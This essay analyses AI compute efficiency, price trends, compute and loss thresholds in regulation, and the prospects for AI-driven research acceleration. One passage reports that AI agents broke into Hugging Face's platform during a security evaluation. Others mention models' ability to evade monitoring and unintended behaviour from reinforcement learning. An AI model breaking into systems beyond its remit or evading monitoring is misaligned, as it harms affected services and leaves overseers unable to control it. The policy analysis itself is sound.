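*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that models trained on small budgets will nearly match those trained on large ones, even if the large budgets keep growing. As a model approaches the irreducible loss, further compute improves it less and less. A developer that expands its budget exponentially faster than everyone else will therefore end up with only a small advantage.

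Hans Gundlach also led *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, whose findings conflict with his other paper on whether new methods will keep making small runs more efficient. If the largest gains grow with scale, small budgets miss most of them.

The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues shows how much depends on whether new methods help small runs as well as large ones. Suppose one run uses 10²¹ FLOP and another uses 10²⁵. The large budget then grows 1,000-fold while the small one stays the same, and new methods multiply effective compute by 1,000, either for both runs or only for the large one.

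| | Reducible loss, small run | Reducible loss, large run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.64 | 0.16 | about 0.5 |
| Both runs gain from new methods | 0.22 | 0.02 | about 0.2 |
| Only the large run gains | 0.64 | 0.02 | about 0.6 |

In the second row, the gap between the small run and the large one has mostly closed, although the large run now has ten million times the small run's budget. In the third row, the gap has widened, and only cheaper chips could narrow it.

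The evidence is mixed on whether efficiency gains favour large or small training runs. The Transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale, and the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones seems to grow too. But better filtering of training text appears to help small runs more. Distillation also favours groups behind the leaders, since they can learn from models that others paid to train.

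A small gap in loss may still matter a lot. *Meek Models* gives reasons to think that differences in loss track differences in capability. On the combined benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues, though, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so a 10,000-fold difference in budgets always corresponds to about 1.5 units, which is more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. By that measure, models trained on small budgets would not catch up even if they benefited fully from every new method.

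### The price of using a model

Most people who want a capable model can pay to use someone else's. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how the price of a given level of performance changed between April 2024 and October 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, then fitted the logarithm of that cost as a function of the model's score and the date. Counting the whole benchmark matters because a reasoning model can cost less per token but more per answer, since it writes far more tokens.

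Among models that offered the best score for their price, the price of reaching a given score on hard science and mathematics questions fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Across all models, it fell little more than half as fast. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers each caused part of the fall. To isolate the effect of better methods, the researchers looked only at open models, which should sell close to cost because anyone can host them. After they adjusted for falling hardware prices, the price of a given score still fell about 3-fold a year. Their coding data covered only 19 models, too few to rule out the possibility of no progress.

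Prices fell fastest for the strongest models. The price of a given score on the science benchmark fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. People who need a strong model may therefore have to wait only a few months for a much lower price, while those content with a weak one gain little.

However, the cost of running a whole benchmark stayed level or rose over the same period, because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Testing some models on the coding benchmark cost thousands of dollars. This looks like a rebound effect in which savings go toward better results, though the data cover evaluators' runs, not ordinary customers' purchases. For a university group, last year's abilities get cheaper, but studying this year's best models does not. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that evaluators publish the price of a score next to the score, similar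 to the "price tag" in "Green AI".

### Dangerous capabilities and compute thresholds

Training costs fall for harmful abilities as well as useful ones. Anson Ho of Epoch AI describes the worry that soon after leading models become good enough to help novices make biological weapons, novices may have enough compute to train such models themselves. Pilz and colleagues take some comfort in the fact that the largest developers will probably encounter a dangerous capability first. Those developers can then test for it and warn others, and governments can use the delay to prepare defences. By the calculation above, a group with a thousandth of the leader's budget would be about three to seven years behind, though the delay would end at once if the leader's model were published or leaked.

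Efficiency gains also weaken rules tied to a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer then has to assess and reduce those risks. If required compute falls 3-fold a year, a result that took 10²⁵ FLOP takes 3.7 × 10²³ three years later, under 4% of the threshold. If it falls 10-fold a year, the same result takes 10²². The European Commission can change the threshold and can designate models that fall below it, but someone has to notice that a small run has produced a capable model.

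California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish argues that this threshold alone would miss some capable models. According to IT之家, he said that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's model-sharing platform during a security evaluation in July 2026. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers, a change it expects would affect its own models more than most competitors'. A tenfold cut offsets about two years of efficiency gains at 3-fold a year, or one year at 10-fold.

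International agreements that would cap the size of training runs face the same difficulty. Forethought discusses a proposal to cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and ban some research on algorithms, because the compute needed for a given result falls about 3-fold a year. Forethought argues that if most past gains depended on larger runs, efficiency will improve more slowly under a cap, so the cap would last longer and there would be less need to restrict research. The same reasoning counts against the *AI 2040* plan, which would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing progress in algorithms, because larger runs would make scale-dependent methods so much better than their rivals that researchers would almost certainly find them.

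Anthropic's disclosure is evidence against relying on such a cap. McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement in capability to better algorithms, with training budgets for most models staying below 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN sees this as bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones could soon be dangerous. Still, even 10²⁵ FLOP would take a machine with eight H100s about 80 years at 50% utilization. A compute rule can still identify who can train a leading model today, but it needs regular revision to remain a good measure of what those models can do.

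### Limiting loss instead of compute

A limit on loss would not need such revision, because loss measures the result of training, including the effect of better methods. In November 2026 Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than compute alone, since gains in compute efficiency seem to drive much of the acceleration in AI research.

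In December, Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), another Chinese report, describes them.

The most serious problem is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, about 0.88 compared with 0.90, but scores only 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while o3 scores 149. A limit on loss set between those two values would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

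Kaplan also objects that developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce behaviour that people didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

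Ivanov's study of open models helps quantify the first objection. Scores at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as the best scores overall, so if closed models behave the same way, a limit on loss would slow progress by about half at most. Companies would probably work harder on everything the limit didn't cover, weakening its effect further. Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages and other text, and the choice of text made little difference to the result. This partly answers the worry that OpenAI's losses are misleading because they were measured only on code.

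Larsen and colleagues, at the AI Futures Project, support a loss limit as one part of a larger system. They think outside auditors could catch crude cheating, and that a third party could compare companies' models by testing them all on the same text. They worry more that companies would keep finding more efficient methods without using them, an incentive Lorica also notes. Capabilities could then jump if a company broke the limit or someone stole the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well. They add that a temporary delay is still worth having unless the later jump does more harm than the extra time does good.

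Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal says he also wants independent auditors inside the companies. A capability score would reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, but it would bring back the usual problems with benchmarks, which soon become too easy and which developers can train for.

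### Whether AI research could speed up without more chips

Kaplan's third measure concerns the feedback loop that could arise if AI systems did most AI research. Those systems could improve training methods much faster than anyone could build chip factories. With the number of chips fixed, effective compute can grow only through the compute multiplier, so the loop depends on how quickly research produces efficiency gains. More efficient training would make the systems more capable researchers, and more efficient inference would let the same chips run more of them.

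In the usual model, as Epoch AI's Ho explains it, each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, where r measures the returns to research. If the amount of AI research grows in proportion to efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, then with r = 2 the next two take about 2.8 and 2 months, and progress accelerates. With r = 0.5, they take 8 and 16 months, and progress slows. The dividing line is r = 1, and published estimates fall on both sides of it.

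Those estimates of r assumed that efficiency improves 3-fold a year. Ho's own guess of 10-fold would roughly double r, because r compares growth on a logarithmic scale. But the model wrongly counts gains from larger training runs as gains from research. By Forethought's figures, efficiency would have improved only about half as fast at a fixed budget. Correcting for that would cut r almost by half, so the two corrections nearly cancel. Neither is reliable enough to show whether r is above or below 1.

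Experiments also need chips. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Some other ideas only help larger models, so training GPT-2 to reason step by step, for example, would probably have been a waste of time.

Whether extra AI researchers could make up for scarce chips depends on how easily one can replace the other. Economists often write this as

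speed of research = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, there is a limit to how much extra labour can speed up research. Even unlimited labour could make research at most 4 times as fast if σ = 0.67, and 32 times as fast if σ = 0.83. If σ is 1 or above, there is no limit.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave about 2.6, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute. A second model, which assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, gave a value near zero, which would mean that extra researchers are almost useless without more chips. Four companies are too few to settle which model is right, but the disagreement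 shows the need to study how much researchers can learn from experiments far smaller than the models they want to improve.

Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that limited compute would slow the loop but probably wouldn't prevent it. AI researchers could design better experiments and learn more from small ones. As methods improve, the same chips can run more experiments at any given level of capability. His argument is strongest for ideas that work at every scale. For an idea that helps only in the largest runs, the number of chips still limits how many tests researchers can run.

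People usually use scale-dependent gains to argue that chips will be a bottleneck, but Forethought points out that these gains could also support the opposite view. Each increase in compute may make a new set of methods possible. If AI took over research when the largest runs were at 10³² FLOP, it might find many improvements that nobody could have found at 10²⁷. In that case, past progress at small fixed budgets would be a poor guide to future progress.

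Ho sees other ways around the bottleneck, such as a method that scales much better than the Transformer, many small improvements, or better environments for reinforcement learning. But he asks why people haven't already found such improvements if they are easy to find. He expects AI to speed up its own development, but gives only about a 15% chance that efficiency could improve 100,000-fold in a year.

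McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. The recent Claude models show that capabilities can improve without much larger runs, but Anthropic hasn't said how much compute it used for the experiments behind those models, so they don't show that research can speed up without more chips. If that amount grew quickly, the bottleneck may have moved from training runs to experiments.
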